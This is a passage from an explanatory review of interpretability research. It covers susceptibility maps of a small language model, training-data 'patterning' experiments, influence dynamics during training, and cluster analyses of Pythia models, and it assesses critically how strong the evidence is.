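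Wang and colleagues infer that the model has developed some mechanism, possibly spread across many attention heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them. They don't explain how it works and leave that to future research. The paper's abstract is less cautious and describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens".

The ordering is good evidence that the heads respond differently to long and short runs, but it doesn't establish that the model counts. As a run grows, spaces make up a larger share of the recent text, so the output of a head that averaged over this text would change gradually without the head keeping a count. One test for counting, which the paper doesn't report, would be to check whether the model predicts the end of a run at the right length, for example after eight spaces when the surrounding lines of code begin with eight.

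The tokenizer also helps make the fin prominent. It often splits off the space between two words, so the model frequently has to predict spaces. "Embryology of a Language Model" acknowledges that a different tokenizer could lead to different structures.

### What a plot of principal components misses

Wang and colleagues also plotted the data along its first three principal components, without UMAP. The arrangement from tail to head and the separation of the induction patterns are still visible. The fin disappears, and its tokens form a dense clump among the others.

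The authors take this as a reason to use UMAP. The information that sets the fin apart seems to lie in PC4 and beyond, which a three-dimensional plot leaves out. There is also no particular reason to use PC3 as the third axis, since its share of 0.58% is not far above those of PC4 (0.33%), PC5 (0.28%) and PC6 (0.22%). The streak of numbers appears only in PC5. UMAP doesn't require choosing between components because it uses all 16 susceptibilities to find each point's neighbours.

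UMAP can make such a large feature out of such small differences because, with 260,000 points, each point has many others with almost the same PC1 and PC2 values. The smaller components can then determine which of these are its nearest neighbours, even though everything beyond PC3 adds up to 1.61% of the variance.

The fin may matter to the model even if it accounts for little of the variance. In April, the direction that identified the induction heads accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in its layer. The fin's size on the map can't be used to judge its importance either, because of UMAP's distortions.

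### Four training runs

Wang and colleagues made the same maps for three more seeds. All four models end up with a similar layout, including bands from belly to back and a spacing fin, even though different attention heads do the corresponding work:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Do the fin's tokens split off first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | yes |
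| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | yes |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | no |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | no |

This is good evidence that the layout doesn't depend on which head performs which function. The per-pattern susceptibilities also support this, since their curves have similar overall shapes in all four runs.

The paper's conclusion goes further, describing a "remarkable universality of the developmental trajectories" and suggesting that a language model's architecture and data may determine its organising principles. The fin doesn't fit this claim well, because all four models grow one but its tokens first leave the body in only two of them. The authors studied the other seeds less closely than the first and do not know why the paths differ.

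Some of the difference could come from the choice of snapshots. The researchers used the same four steps for every seed, although the stage boundaries vary slightly between runs. In seeds 3 and 4, a group of spacing tokens could have split off and rejoined between two snapshots.

All four runs used the same architecture, tokenizer and training distribution. Their similar layouts are therefore evidence about how this small model develops when trained on this text, but they don't show whether other language models would develop the same way.

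## Tests by retraining and in larger models (late 2025 to 2026)

If the spacing fin and the orange belly reflect patterns in the training text, changing the text should change the map in predictable ways. Wang and Murfet tested this in January 2026 by retraining the small model on altered data. They call the approach "patterning": working out what training data would give a model a desired internal structure.

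### Removing one fin and growing another

To remove the spacing fin, they shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space and deleted runs of spaces before line breaks, but left tabs alone. On the retrained model's map, the tokens that used to form the fin have moved towards the tail and spread out. Long runs no longer join the body in an orderly way.

To produce a new fin, the researchers gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 such brackets. A fin of delimiters then appeared at the serpent's head, with its tokens arranged by run length like those in the spacing fin.

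Wang and Murfet designed both edits by eye from the original map. The edits therefore test whether the map responds to training data, but they don't test any formula for choosing the data.

The comparison behind the first result is fairly clean because both spacing maps use the same original text. However, the retrained model's training text contained hardly any long runs of spaces, and a model may respond to unfamiliar text in a disorderly way for many reasons. Its loss was slightly higher than the original model's on ordinary text but nearly the same on the shortened text, so most of the damage seems confined to runs of spaces.

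The delimiter map is harder to interpret because it uses the edited text, which is full of long runs of brackets that are rare in the original. Some of the new fin could come from having these tokens on the map, regardless of what the model learned in training. Mapping the original model on the same edited text would help settle this, but Wang and Murfet don't report doing so.

### Blocking and speeding up the induction circuit

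Their induction experiment uses susceptibilities to choose the data. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row per attention head and one column per token. A small change dh in how much each token counts in the data shifts the heads' average component losses by dμ. Up to a constant factor,

dμ = χ · dh

To get a desired shift, one solves the equation in reverse:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target. If the target is the pattern of heads in PC2, the solution reweights each token in proportion to its PC2 value.

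In practice they used a cruder rule. Tokens with PC2 values below −2, many of them induction patterns, received a new weight in the training loss. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received an intermediate weight. At weight 0, a token stays in the text but the model's errors on it don't count. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four weights:

| Weight | Induction heads | PC2's share of variance (first seed) |
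|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than baseline | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger than baseline, often three | 2.16% |

At weight 0, the average susceptibilities for induction patterns were about ten times smaller than at baseline. At weights 2 and 4, they rose sooner but ended only slightly higher. The previous-token heads in layer 0 responded similarly to the weights.

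The August paper linked the thickening of the serpent's body to PC2's growing share of the variance. As expected, that share is smallest when the circuit is missing. But it is also lower at weight 4 than at baseline, even though the heads are stronger and more numerous at weight 4. PC2's share can therefore help show whether the circuit exists, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

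The changes also affected other kinds of token. Setting the weight to 0 somewhat shifted the susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and the two fin edits changed those for numbers. All three altered weights gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the baseline, so even extra training on induction made the model slightly worse overall.

Almost any theory of learning would predict the result at weight 0, because training does little to teach a model to copy repeated tokens when predicting them doesn't lower its loss. The choice of tokens is more informative, because the tokens selected using PC2 matter for the circuit. But the ordinary definition of an induction pattern would also select many such tokens, with almost no computation. Wang and Murfet don't compare their rule with this or any other simple rule.

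The experiment is also a loose test of the formula. The formula describes small changes around a trained model, and it calls for opposite changes to tokens at the two ends of PC2. The experiment made large changes from the start of training and did not change the tokens with positive values.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The same paper includes a harder test of the formula, on a task that Li and colleagues had introduced in 2025. Small transformers learn to judge whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts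 accepts them.

When two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used susceptibilities to look for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. They found two kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding more of them should make the nesting solution less attractive.
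- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead for most of their length. Adding more of them should make the counting solution less attractive.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the added examples don't directly teach either one.

Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on each version of the data. On the original data, the models' average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310, where 1 would mean that every model checks nesting. With extra almost-nested strings, accuracy fell to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. With extra almost-equal strings, it rose to 0.497.

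Both shifts are in the predicted direction, and they are harder to explain in other ways than the induction result is. The results support the proposed mechanism less well. Almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended. Almost-equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that describes small changes. For example, the added almost-nested strings made up 18% of the training set.

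### The same examples at different times

Three months earlier, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) had studied whether the effect of an example depends on when it appears in training. They measured influence, or how the loss on one example changes when another example is given more weight. The calculation resembles that of a susceptibility, but uses the loss on a second example instead of a component's loss. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory, Elliott and Murfet (2026) derive both quantities from one general formula.

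Lee and colleagues began with a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Giving more weight to "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" during the first step and hurt it during the second. Retraining the network without "dog" changed the losses in a similar pattern, so the reversal isn't just a product of the sampling method.

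They also followed influence through the training of Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. Influence among induction tokens began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early on, but soon began to interfere with each other. The public snapshots of Pythia-14M are too far apart to show when induction heads form, so the group retrained the model and saved it every 100 steps. Influence among repeated tokens rose sharply just after the induction heads began to appear.

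The most direct evidence about timing comes from a 3-million-parameter transformer. Lee and colleagues gave induction tokens four times their normal weight for only 500 steps, and varied when those steps fell:

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | delayed, or never stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | little change in timing |
| 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | earlier |

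Without extra weight, the heads formed at about step 7,000. With the later windows, they formed as early as step 5,000. All the models had the same starting parameters and order of data, so the differences come from the timing of the extra weight. The main weakness is that each window had only one run.

This experiment chose tokens by the ordinary definition of an induction pattern, and that was enough to speed up the heads. The speed-up in Wang and Murfet's patterning result therefore doesn't show that PC2 is a better guide than the ordinary definition. They applied extra weight from the first step, yet their models showed no delay, perhaps because the weight stayed in place through the later period when it helps.

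### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

All the maps described so far come from a 3-million-parameter model without MLPs. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, which has a more standard design and a vocabulary about ten times as large. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, or 780,000 in total, and estimated the susceptibilities of 32 components for each token.

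To find clusters without UMAP, they first subtracted each token's average across the components, which removes most of the response that the components share. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of the members' total link strength leads outside the group.

The search found 510 clusters, a much finer division than the eight coloured types on the August map. Many of them separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as the names of months and seasons, or the letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described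 more than 90% of the examples.

Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check whether another method finds the same patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the opening bracket of a function. There were no ready-made autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used some for the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a match when one feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens they checked in a cluster.

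By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they didn't match just by being active everywhere. But the researchers warn against reading too much into the match rate. Some clusters also consist almost entirely of one token, and matches with these are weaker evidence of shared structure because a feature that responds to that token in any context could produce them.

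To check whether the shape of the loss matters, they also repeated the analysis with plain random noise around the trained weights in place of the local posterior. The result was 288 clusters, which were smaller on average and didn't separate opening from closing quotation marks. The loss adds information, although noise alone recovers a good deal of structure.

The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, according to the programme listing by Gordon and colleagues. The April 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2026, another major conference in the field.

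### Larger models and the cost of measuring them

Gordon and colleagues then computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In all five, the clusters from Pythia-14M had conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. Tokens that cluster together in Pythia-14M thus tend to stay near each other in the larger models.

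Searching for clusters in the larger models directly gave fewer of them:

| Model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Larger models presumably don't recognise fewer patterns, so the method is the more likely cause. Gordon and colleagues point out that sampling is harder with more weights and that distances are noisier with more components. A larger model may also respond to so many overlapping patterns that separate clusters blur together. Most of the clusters they found were already known from Pythia-14M, so there is little evidence yet that the method can reveal what else larger models learn.

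The maps of the larger models separate spacing tokens from other tokens, but the paper doesn't describe a fin ordered by run length. Pythia's tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so these models rarely need to predict long runs one space at a time.

Cost is another obstacle. Wang and Murfet estimate the work in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one text:

| Task, for the 3-million-parameter model | Forward passes | Relative to training |
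|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 15 million | 1 |
| Susceptibilities for one map | 40 million | about 3 |
| Susceptibilities for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | about 500 |

To save computation, they measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it until step 20,000. For the Pythia models, Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 H200 graphics processors for up to five days per model.

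Wang and Murfet expect mapping to take less compute relative to training as models grow. The compute for training a model on the ideal amount of data rises with the square of its size, while the compute for measuring a fixed number of components rises in proportion to its size. The number of components grows too, though more slowly. From Pythia-14M to Pythia-1.4B, the parameters increase 100-fold and the components about 13-fold. By this estimate, a map would take about 1,300 times as much compute and ideal training 10,000 times as much. The larger model also needed longer random walks, with 160 steps between draws instead of 55, which reduces the advantage.

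Researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to larger models. Ji and colleagues cite work on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores another model's answers).

### Development in other networks

Gordon and colleagues studied only finished models and did not follow the clusters through training, even in their appendices. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the August map's four snapshots for a larger language model. Three other studies address parts of the same topic.

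The closest study to a repeat used an image classifier, Inception-v1. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measured how its losses on pairs of images vary together when its weights change slightly, and mapped 10,000 images with UMAP. The map has no clear structure before training. Early in training, animals separate from objects. Groups such as dogs form later, followed by finer distinctions. The serpent developed in a similar way, from mixed token types to clear bands. But the evidence for the order is again a series of UMAP pictures, and two of the three authors work at Timaeus.

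*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares previous-token heads across Pythia language models of several sizes, with several seeds of each. The heads consistently emerge between about steps 512 and 2,000, but their positions vary, as they did across the four seeds of the small model. In Pythia-14M, for instance, they tend to form in layer 3 or 4. This supports a shared timetable for one kind of head, but the comparison doesn't use susceptibilities or test the rest of the map.

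Ji and colleagues used Pythia-1B and the task of closing nested brackets to test whether changes in the loss around a component's weights track changes in what the component does. They first identified a circuit for the task by intervening on parts of the model. They then followed all 144 attention heads and MLPs through 154 snapshots of training. At each snapshot, they measured how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights change and how much removing its output alters the model's predictions.

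Changes in the two measures tended to coincide, with a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model rather than from changes specific to individual components. The steepness measure isn't a susceptibility, so the result doesn't contradict the August map. But it shows that two quantities can easily rise together during training without a specific link between them, which is a reason for caution about matching the serpent's changes to the induction circuit by timing alone.
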